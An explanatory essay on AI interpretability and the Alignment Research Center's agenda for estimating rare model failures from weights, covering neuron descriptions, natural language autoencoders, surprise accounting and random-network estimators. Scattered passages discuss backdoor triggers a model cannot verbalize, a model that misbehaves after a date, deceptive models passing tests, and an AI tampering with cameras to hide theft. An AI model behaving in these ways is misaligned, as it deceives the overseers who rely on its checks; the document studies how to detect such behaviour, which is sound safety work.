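Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

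A description of when a neuron activates can miss what the neuron does. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the topic is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone relying on it would have difficulty predicting the neuron's effect, although the effect is easy to put into words.

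Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then tested how well the descriptions predict activity. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

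That is a large improvement where people couldn't write descriptions at all, but it concerns strong activations, which are the easiest to describe and have the most effect. It also measures how much of the damage from losing a given neuron is repaired. We can't tell from the 73% whether the errors would cancel or build up from layer to layer if researchers replaced every neuron in a model with a simulation from its description.

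Hilton responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure is far below Cammarata's 90%, probably because the two refer to different things. Knowing what a neuron mainly does is much easier than knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a behaviour. In AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, ARC could write formulas for five of the 16 neurons, or 31%, but still had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

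### Text that a second model can turn back into activity

A language model can describe the whole state of a layer in a few paragraphs, instead of describing one neuron at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first model receives the activity at one layer for one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reward during training increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

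The researchers score a reconstruction by the share of the variation in activity it captures, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They first trained the pair on Claude's summaries of the input text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Training for reconstruction then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on the researchers' tests, such as predicting a user's occupation from the activity.

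At the same time, the writing steadily got worse. In some early experiments that didn't start from the Claude summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The solutions written by a maths model that OpenAI trained only for correctness deteriorated in much the same way. Training for accuracy tends to make text less readable unless something prevents it. Here, starting from the summaries helped, as did a penalty that limits how far training can change the writing.

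Readable sentences can also be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used another model to check each claim against the input text. When training started from the usual summaries, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%, while the reconstruction score rose from 0.61 to 0.70. When training started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, 99.3% of the claims were still false afterward, but the reconstruction score was nearly as high, at 0.68.

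Part of the reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and descriptions of the last word alone scored 0.67. False claims may also be related to the text in ways that the second model can learn to use. Either way, an English description can carry much of its information in a form that a human reader can't use or would misunderstand. A person could read such a description but could not reliably reject its false claims.

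This experiment used a small model and little training data, and descriptions of larger models are true more often. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of the text were true, as were 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. But its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than the smaller model's, so the score does not measure how true the descriptions are.

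Some activity may be impossible for a model to describe in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other methods could detect it. A description would then omit the trigger, which is what ARC most wants to know.

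The descriptions are still useful for deciding where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it produced any Russian text, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Many of the details in the descriptions were wrong, but that didn't matter here because the researchers could check the training data.

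### Building networks that are easier to read

Developers could also make the network itself easier to explain. An early attempt by Anthropic changed the operation inside each neuron. According to *Anthropic's SoLU softmax linear unit*, the change raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, without reducing the model's performance. But it may have made other features harder to find, so the overall gain in readability is uncertain.

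Cammarata reports a larger gain in image models. The last layer of InceptionV1, a model researchers have studied for years, originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Changes that help a network learn also made this one more readable, so there was no obvious trade-off.

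The results are less favourable when developers require simple connections as well as clear neurons. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all of their weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to trace. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the models less capable. Increasing the size of the model improved this trade-off, so developers could recover some of the lost capability by using more computation.

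This legibility tax reduces the network's performance rather than the explanation's accuracy. ARC wants to explain whatever networks developers train, so it cannot count on developers accepting this loss.

### The case that nothing important is beyond us

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that would limit how much behaviour human-readable explanations have to leave out. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system in a certain class, and in its weak version they can understand most of it. The class is supposed to contain systems whose knowledge is no more complex than ours in the relevant sense, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work and offer no arguments for either version.

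Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with the possibility of "alien concepts", which a model uses but people could never understand, however good the explanation. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, because people might learn it with effort. If alien concepts play a large part in a model's behaviour, any human-readable explanation will leave out something important. They think that research on human-readable explanations depends on at least the weak version of their principle.

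Recent findings about neurons give this view some support. If Cammarata is right that only 2% to 4% of neuron halves remain unexplained, there is little room for alien concepts in single neurons. Such concepts could still exist in how neurons work together. We also can't rule out that someone gave an unfamiliar concept a familiar name because the two were similar on the examples they looked at.

But neither version of the principle would make readable explanations accurate enough for ARC's purpose. The weak version covers only *most* important behaviour, so a model could satisfy it and still have a failure that occurs once in a trillion queries and that nobody understands. The strong version covers such a failure if it is important, but it allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools. A checker may have far less time, like the contractors who judged OpenAI's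 maths models and had 45 seconds per solution.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 458,752 neurons. If each had a perfect 20-word description, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read them all. They would then know what each neuron does but not how the neurons interact, and there are more than six billion pairs of neurons in adjacent layers alone. Most of those pairs probably don't matter, but an explanation of a rare failure has to include the few that do.

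Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that how precise an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. Steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing its safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how models work to monitoring them and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the growing need for such work. Partial explanations can be very useful for this work, even if they could never support an estimate of one in a trillion.

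### How much of the loss is due to readability

Most of these measurements compare a readable explanation with the network itself. They therefore combine the accuracy lost by making the explanation readable with the accuracy lost because researchers don't yet know how to explain networks well. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a readable explanation with the best unreadable one.

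The natural language autoencoders come closest to allowing this comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions before reconstructing the activity from them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so they probably didn't contain a hidden code in their choice of words. The score fell substantially when the researchers made changes a human reader would want, either removing contradictions to make the text coherent or condensing it to two or three sentences.

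Making the descriptions more readable does seem to reduce their accuracy, but the test probably exaggerates the loss. The second model had learned to reconstruct activity from the original, messier descriptions, and might do better if it were trained on the tidy ones. Some of the decline in writing quality was also avoidable. Removing one mathematical adjustment from the reward made the text substantially better written for the same reconstruction score, although training took longer and one other measure got slightly worse.

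*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons with readable meanings to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers don't have to use concepts that people can name, but they also had the advantage of the labels. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

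The evidence so far suggests that immature methods cause much of the loss in accuracy. Researchers have greatly improved their descriptions of neurons since 2023, and some changes have made networks or descriptions more readable with little or no loss of accuracy. If readability were the main constraint, we would expect each gain in readability to clearly reduce accuracy, and vice versa. The remaining loss probably comes mostly from limits on length, since a person can read only so much. It should be greatest for rare behaviour, which can depend on details that are safe to ignore the rest of the time.

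AlgZoo would be a good place to measure how much accuracy explanations lose when they have to be readable. Researchers could add random noise to the weights of the 432-parameter network to produce many variants, as ARC suggests for testing estimates, and measure each variant's true accuracy by sampling. They could then estimate that accuracy from explanations a person can follow in an hour and from explanations of any length and form, and compare the errors. But they would first need an unrestricted explanation that gives a good estimate, and ARC has yet to find one, even though it doesn't require its explanations to be readable.

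## Checking an explanation by algorithm instead of by reading

If nobody reads an explanation, people have to trust the algorithm that uses it and the search that found it. ARC has proposed several ways to justify that trust. They are precise enough to test on small examples, but nobody has made them work together on a trained network of any size.

### What it means to match sampling

Most of these proposals now start from the matching sampling principle. In its first version, given in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the principle holds that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, that meet four conditions for any tolerance ε:

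- π is no longer than a constant multiple of θ.
- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. For a property that holds in half of all runs, the typical error is then half a percentage point.

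These limits are too loose to be useful for rare behaviour. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹² and ε is again 0.01. The variance is then also about 10⁻¹², so the estimate may be off by 10⁻⁸, which is ten thousand times the true value. An estimate of zero would therefore meet the error condition for this network. ARC's methods can usefully estimate the probability of a catastrophe only if, as ARC also expects, they do much better than sampling on trained networks.

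The limit on length is partly practical, because ARC wants to learn the explanation π alongside θ, and a much larger π would slow the process down. ARC also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its size.

One of ARC's examples shows what π records and what G has to compute. A circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Ten thousand samples would be enough to notice the gap. The cause might be that several gates reuse the same inputs, which π can record. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then π records only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The 49% has no deeper explanation, so G has to run the 1,024 combinations, or as many as time allows, and treat the rest as equally likely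 to give 0 or 1.

### An explanation that contains only the answer

This version of the principle has a trivial solution that explains nothing. The explanation could be the true average itself, which G would copy. The result would be short, fast and perfectly accurate.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a context c. G must estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context, and its squared error, averaged over contexts, has to match that of sampling. The explanation cannot depend on which context is chosen. With 100-bit contexts there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, while the explanation of a trillion-parameter network has room for roughly a trillion numbers. The explanation is too small to list all the averages, so it has to contain information that G can use to compute them.

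ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because the context might be a program that the network runs, and no fixed explanation could cover the structure of every possible program. If the output varies a lot in ordinary contexts, an estimator could satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong in one context in a billion.

Developers also choose to ask how often a model causes a catastrophe, rather than drawing that question at random. For a very specific question that takes n bits to state, Christiano expects that the estimator may need another n bits of advice. A thousand-bit question would then come with a thousand bits of advice, which is more than enough to write down a probability. The search wouldn't have access to the true probability of catastrophe, so any number it wrote into the advice would probably be wrong.

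### What a mechanistic estimator may not assume

G is required to be mechanistic to exclude this kind of shortcut. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a working rule that unseen inputs might not behave like the ones already seen, and the rule applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an estimator may not conclude that two neurons are correlated just because they rose and fell together on 100 samples, even if the samples came from a mechanistic description of an earlier layer. The estimator may use randomness to choose which parts to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat those parts as representative.

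Removing the randomness from a method doesn't make it mechanistic either. Wu (2025) points out in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that you could replace the random inputs with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output no fast test can distinguish from random numbers. The method would then give the same answer every time, but it would still generalize from examples.

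A problem from number theory shows what a mechanistic estimate assumes instead. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 of these numbers add up to 40, the sampling estimate of the average score of all the numbers is 0.04. ARC's mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the scores average zero and that one number's score has no bearing on another's, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

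Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. The second was unproved when ARC gave the example, though ARC noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. ARC admits that such an estimator could perform terribly if an assumption were false, but holds that there would then be an argument showing why, and that someone could add this argument to the explanation.

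No program can check whether an estimator is "mechanistic", because the word has no formal definition. ARC's researchers rely on a shared sense of the word that they consider firm enough to guide their work. One of them describes the aim as breaking a big, terrifying object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but studying neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from their interactions. The pieces therefore have to be independent as well as simple, and the estimator assumes by default that they are independent.

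### Scoring an explanation in bits

Surprise accounting gives each explanation a score in bits, where lower is better, so that a search algorithm can compare candidates without a human reader. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing one flip of a fair coin. The score adds the surprise of the explanation itself, including all the observations and assumptions it relies on, to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known.

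ARC analyzes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
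| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes one bit and lowers the surprise of each TRUE output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates become informative when we compare the two halves connection by connection. At each of the eight connections nearest the inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate. At each of the seven later connections, either both halves have one or neither does. Recording these 15 facts takes 15 bits. They imply that the two halves tend to produce different values. The correlation between those values is −1 at the inputs, weakens by half at each layer, and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance that the output is TRUE to 78.125%.

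Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, which takes seven more bits to record for the seven pairs. With this difference included, one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two must always be true and no surprise is left.

The score can also help decide when to stop searching. ARC proposes comparing an explanation's total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC knows the search can stop at 23 bits here because it built the circuit, filling one half at random and copying its negation into the other. The amount of optimization would be much harder to work out for a trained network.

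The third row of the table suggests a difficulty for automatic search. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, so it barely improves the score, but the full explanation requires it. A search that kept only clear improvements might stop at 107 bits.

A more serious problem is that the score reflects only observed behaviour. In the example, all 256 outputs were known. Suppose instead that a model has run a billion times without a catastrophe. One explanation puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻¹² per run, and another puts it at 10⁻¹⁸. The record is only about 0.0014 bits more surprising under the first explanation, so if the first is true but takes one bit more to state, the false one gets the better score.

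The score can therefore favour a correct explanation of a rare behaviour only when the same structure also explains something common, such as the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. ARC hopes this will usually be the case. It plans to minimize total surprise throughout training, partly so that the explanation accounts for any backdoor as training creates it.

### A checker for outrageous coincidences

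Surprise accounting only ranks explanations. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes a checker that would accept or reject them. The paper builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that there is a reason for any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics.

The coincidence concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits, with every output coming from exactly one input. A circuit has the property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random shuffle would send about a thousand of them to outputs that do too. The chance that it would send none there is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with the property almost certainly has it for a reason. For larger n, nobody could confirm the property by trying every input.

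ARC conjectures that there is a fast verifier V that reads a circuit and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some π of manageable length (polynomial in the circuit's size) makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

An earlier version used circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because a verifier could have passed by trying a few random inputs, without any advice.

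The two conditions resemble completeness and soundness in prover-verifier games. V must not accept a false claim whatever string it is given, whereas the verifier of Kirchner and colleagues had to resist only provers of the same design as the helpful one. But their definition of soundness covers every problem, while V's covers only most random circuits. V might accept a false claim about a circuit designed for that purpose, and a trained network is also far from random.

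The gap can be wide for circuits with some structure. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. About 37% of such circuits have the property by chance. V must accept every circuit that has the property, including these, and the advice for them can only describe the unchanged bits. The other 63% leave the same bits unchanged, so V will accept the same advice for them even though they lack the property. ARC considers this unavoidable.

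If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given one extra assumption, repeated filtering can bring the share of false acceptances arbitrarily close to zero. If each round halved the original 1%, ten rounds would reduce it to about one circuit in 100,000, though the guarantee would still be about random circuits.

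Nobody has found such a verifier, and many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If it is false, ARC says it might stop believing that networks can be explained in its sense and change direction. If it is true, ARC expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. People would therefore need a reason other than proof to trust even a verifier that worked. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists, and finding it could be impossibly slow.

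### True statements chosen to mislead

Wu points out that ARC's ideal estimator could not be sound in the way a proof checker is. Someone who cherry-picked the arguments given to the estimator might be able to lead it to any wrong answer they liked.

Suppose an algorithm estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculations to go on, its natural estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90, because the average digit is 4.5. Each calculation it receives replaces one 4.5 with the true digit. If it receives only the nine calculations that give digits of 5 or higher, which add up to 60, its estimate rises to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The true sum is 78, so the estimate is less accurate than it was with no calculations, even though a program could confirm every one of them.

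ARC has looked for a rule that would exclude such estimates. Under its principle of unpredictable errors, an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. Anyone who knew that the nine digits were chosen for their size would predict that 109.5 is too high, so a good estimator should have corrected for it.

ARC has not managed to state the principle formally. One attempt required an estimator's current estimate to equal its forecast of what it would estimate after being given more arguments. But an estimator could meet this requirement by applying a special rule to questions about itself, without improving its estimates of anything else.

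A second attempt required the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors over a whole class of problems. This requirement caused problems even in basic examples. Calculating the exact weights for combining simple estimates of the average product of several correlated random variables would be as hard as 3-SAT, which has no known efficient algorithm. For the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, the combined estimate could be negative even when all the numbers were positive. ARC left the question open and turned to other approaches.

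### Explaining a network while it trains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s present defence against cherry-picking is to control where the explanation comes from. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm E runs alongside the training algorithm T and receives the same random choices. E may use at most a constant multiple of T's computation. If E uses as much as T, the total computation is twice that of training alone. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

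In a prover-verifier game, the verifier commits first and then faces a prover who may be trying to deceive it. Here the estimator comes first and the training algorithm second, so someone could design the training to fool that estimator. The explaining algorithm comes last and is controlled by the people who want an accurate estimate, so their adversary may shape the network but doesn't write the explanation. ARC therefore thinks the estimator doesn't need a defence against deceptive explanations.

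ARC also describes a case in which the estimator could not check the explanation in any reasonable time. Suppose training tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. The high average comes from luck and selection, and nothing in the weights accounts for it. E has observed the selection and can record that this network is an extreme case, but the estimator cannot quickly confirm this. Verification would therefore multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, or about a trillion for a trillion-parameter network.

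Cryptography provides another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. This is called indistinguishability obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center concedes that if a network's weights were obfuscated this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless. It plans instead to record each structure as it forms during training.

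Proofs can be obfuscated too. Wu describes a procedure for rewriting proofs. If two proofs of the same statement are equally long, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. The rewritten proofs are still valid, so a checker would accept them, but neither would show why the statement is true. Passing a check therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation contains the reason for a behaviour.

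The scheme requires observing the whole of training. A company that downloads a model has no record of how the model's structure formed. A developer that keeps refining a base model it trained years earlier also lacks this record, and ARC might have to ask it to retrain from scratch. The accuracy guarantee covers only the actual output of E, so an outside inspector couldn't rely on it for a file that a developer merely claims is that output.

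One idea in *Competing with sampling* would make part of the explanation easy to check. The explanation would be a program that is shorter than the weights and quickly rebuilds them. The estimator would run the program and reject it if the result differed from the actual weights. It would then analyse the program with a method designed for objects that have no structure left to compress.

This test would reject any false compression, but it could accept an incomplete one, and the estimator would then treat any structure still hidden in the short program as chance. No known method can efficiently certify that a program can't be compressed further. ARC also doesn't know whether a search running alongside training would find the compression in time.

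The shortest description of a network isn't always useful. AlphaZero is a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would be enough to reproduce its network exactly, but only by repeating the training. ARC imagines adding a series of longer programs that each run faster. So far these are only sketches. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

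### Brute facts and how to limit them

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) doubts that the search could find the right explanations at all. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because the plan no longer seemed viable.

The main objection concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and an explanation has to take this as given. But if an explanation can take any observed regularity as given, it could assume that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to. A deceptive model would show the same regularity in tests, so the explanation would not reveal the deception.

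Matolcsi also worries that the search for an explanation could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory of gravity that connects these facts. A score that rewards economy would reward the search if it discovered that theory. The search might then use its whole budget on science that the model hasn't learned and never reach the facts that matter for deception.

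Explanations that refer to goals cause a different problem. If an AI guards a diamond with cameras trained on it, we could explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI is competent and that its goal is for them to show one. This explanation fits equally well if the AI has stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

In the discussion under the post, an ARC researcher came to agree that no realistic application could avoid the question of brute facts. Christiano replied more fully in 2026. In 2025 ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent, the estimator should be able to predict that figure more accurately than test games would.

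ARC has also stopped trying to decide which parts of a model deserve explaining. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should serve for all typical questions, and the estimator would use more computation to handle unstructured detail. For facts about the outside world, the search would favor the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would not select it.

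This answer would work well for the model that misbehaves once it is convinced that 2032 has arrived. The explanation could assume that no training document has a date that late, and derive the model's good behaviour from that. Developers could then change that assumption and calculate a new estimate.

The answer is less convincing about where the estimator gets its facts. ARC would let it learn about the data by ordinary sampling, because training has optimized the model's weights to look good, and possibly to fool people, but nothing has optimized nature that way. However, people and other AI systems write much of the data that models see, and some of them have reasons to mislead. Christiano also agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the second one will be aligned. Matolcsi replied only that it was no longer possible to keep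 up with the details.

The new position is easier to refute because, if ARC can't explain a purely computational system, it can no longer attribute the failure to brute facts about the world. ARC has yet to explain even the small networks in AlgZoo. Matolcsi put the chance that the full programme would work at about zero, and recalled that colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the odds of finding them tractably below even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, this may well become clear within six to twelve months. The main doubt is therefore whether a search can find accurate explanations at all, even if no one needs to be able to check them.

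### What people would still have to judge

If the search succeeds, ARC's preferred scheme does not have to give up a more accurate explanation for a more checkable one, because the search may use any explanation of the permitted length, even one that nobody could verify. People instead have to check the estimator and the explaining algorithm, and decide whether to accept their assumptions.

That is probably a good exchange, because an explanation may be as large as the network and differs for every network, while researchers can study one estimator for years. People who rely on Lean make a similar exchange when they trust its kernel. But the kernel's rules never lead from true statements to false ones, whereas an estimator's default assumption of independence will sometimes be wrong.

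The trade-off between checkability and accuracy could reappear if people accept only estimators whose assumptions they understand. Covariance propagation, a simple method in Wu's thesis, follows the distribution of a network's activity from layer to layer. At each layer it replaces the true distribution with a bell-shaped one that has the same averages and correlations. The assumption of a bell shape is easy to state, and the estimates get worse as the real activity departs from it. A more flexible description could be more accurate, but people would find it harder to say when it would fail. Wu notes that in methods like this one, the estimator arguably already contains the insight that an explanation would have supplied.

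How much accuracy people would give up depends on how many estimators they have to judge. ARC has long hoped for a single, simple estimator that works for any computation. *Competing with sampling* shows that an estimator for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, would also work for every network architecture. People would then have only one set of assumptions to examine, and could examine it thoroughly. At present ARC develops separate methods for different kinds of network, each with its own approximations.

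Researchers can find some of an estimator's errors by testing it on common behaviour or on networks with planted triggers. People would still have to assume that it makes similar errors on behaviour nobody has observed. A mechanistic estimator may not itself extrapolate from observed behaviour in this way, but people deciding whether to rely on it would have little else to go on.

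## How much of the advantage would be lost

If requiring checkable explanations made mechanistic estimates worse than sampling, developers could go back to sampling. They can therefore lose at most the advantage that mechanistic estimates have over sampling. Researchers have measured this advantage mainly in networks with random weights, where it ranges from nothing to a factor of about a thousand.

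### The lead in untrained networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks had random weights and no training. The task was to estimate a network's average output from its weights, for inputs drawn from a bell curve.

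Their method never runs the network. It describes the activity at each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far the activity departs from a bell-shaped distribution. The cumulants of the inputs are known, and the algorithm carries them forward one layer at a time:

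1. It multiplies the cumulants by the layer's weights, which adds no error.
2. It approximates the neurons' nonlinear step by a series of polynomials and calculates the new cumulants, up to some chosen order K.

The averages at the last layer are the estimate.

In a network with n neurons per layer, one run takes about n² operations for each layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so it takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes only about n/ε², fewer by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it applies only when the required error is small enough.

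In tests at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and in some cases the algorithm matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

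The algorithm's lead over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear step with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match that accuracy, about 1,100 times as much computation as the algorithm used.

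In one experiment, Wu and colleagues' method fell behind sampling in very wide networks when they removed two related corrections. The first deals with statistics that involve the same neuron more than once, such as its variance, which are much larger than those that involve different neurons. If the algorithm cuts the series short in the same way for both kinds, the error from the repeated neurons doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the method treats them separately. Without the two corrections, the error stopped falling with width, even though most of the description was still correct.

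This algorithm takes only the weights as input. Random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to record, so requiring explanations to be checkable could not have reduced any of these leads. The requirement would affect trained networks, for which nobody has a comparable result. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, and ARC suspects that the estimator will need an explanation that identifies which ones to track.

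The lead may shrink when training starts. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one sixteen neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training by sampling. They suggest that this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the network being trained was no longer random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

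In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these algorithms. Contestants wrote programs to estimate, by any method, the average activity of each neuron in the last layer of a random network. When it announced the contest, ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, with a minimum value for that share, and lower scores are better.

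The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One entry, which skye_nygaard (2026) describes in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling at 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The method isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that other inputs behave like the chosen ones.

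Another team, Puffi, entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the mechanistic estimator, which is worse than random sampling. The other entry, which combined a structured set of inputs with an analytical calculation for the early layers, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Using only mechanistic methods made this team's score about 18 times worse.

Depth explains much of this, since small errors in the cumulants build up from layer to layer. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a comparison of a basic analytic method with random sampling over many network shapes. The two performed about equally well at the shape used in Phase 1. The analytic method lost its lead before depth 24 at width 64, but kept it until at least depth 48 at width 1,024.

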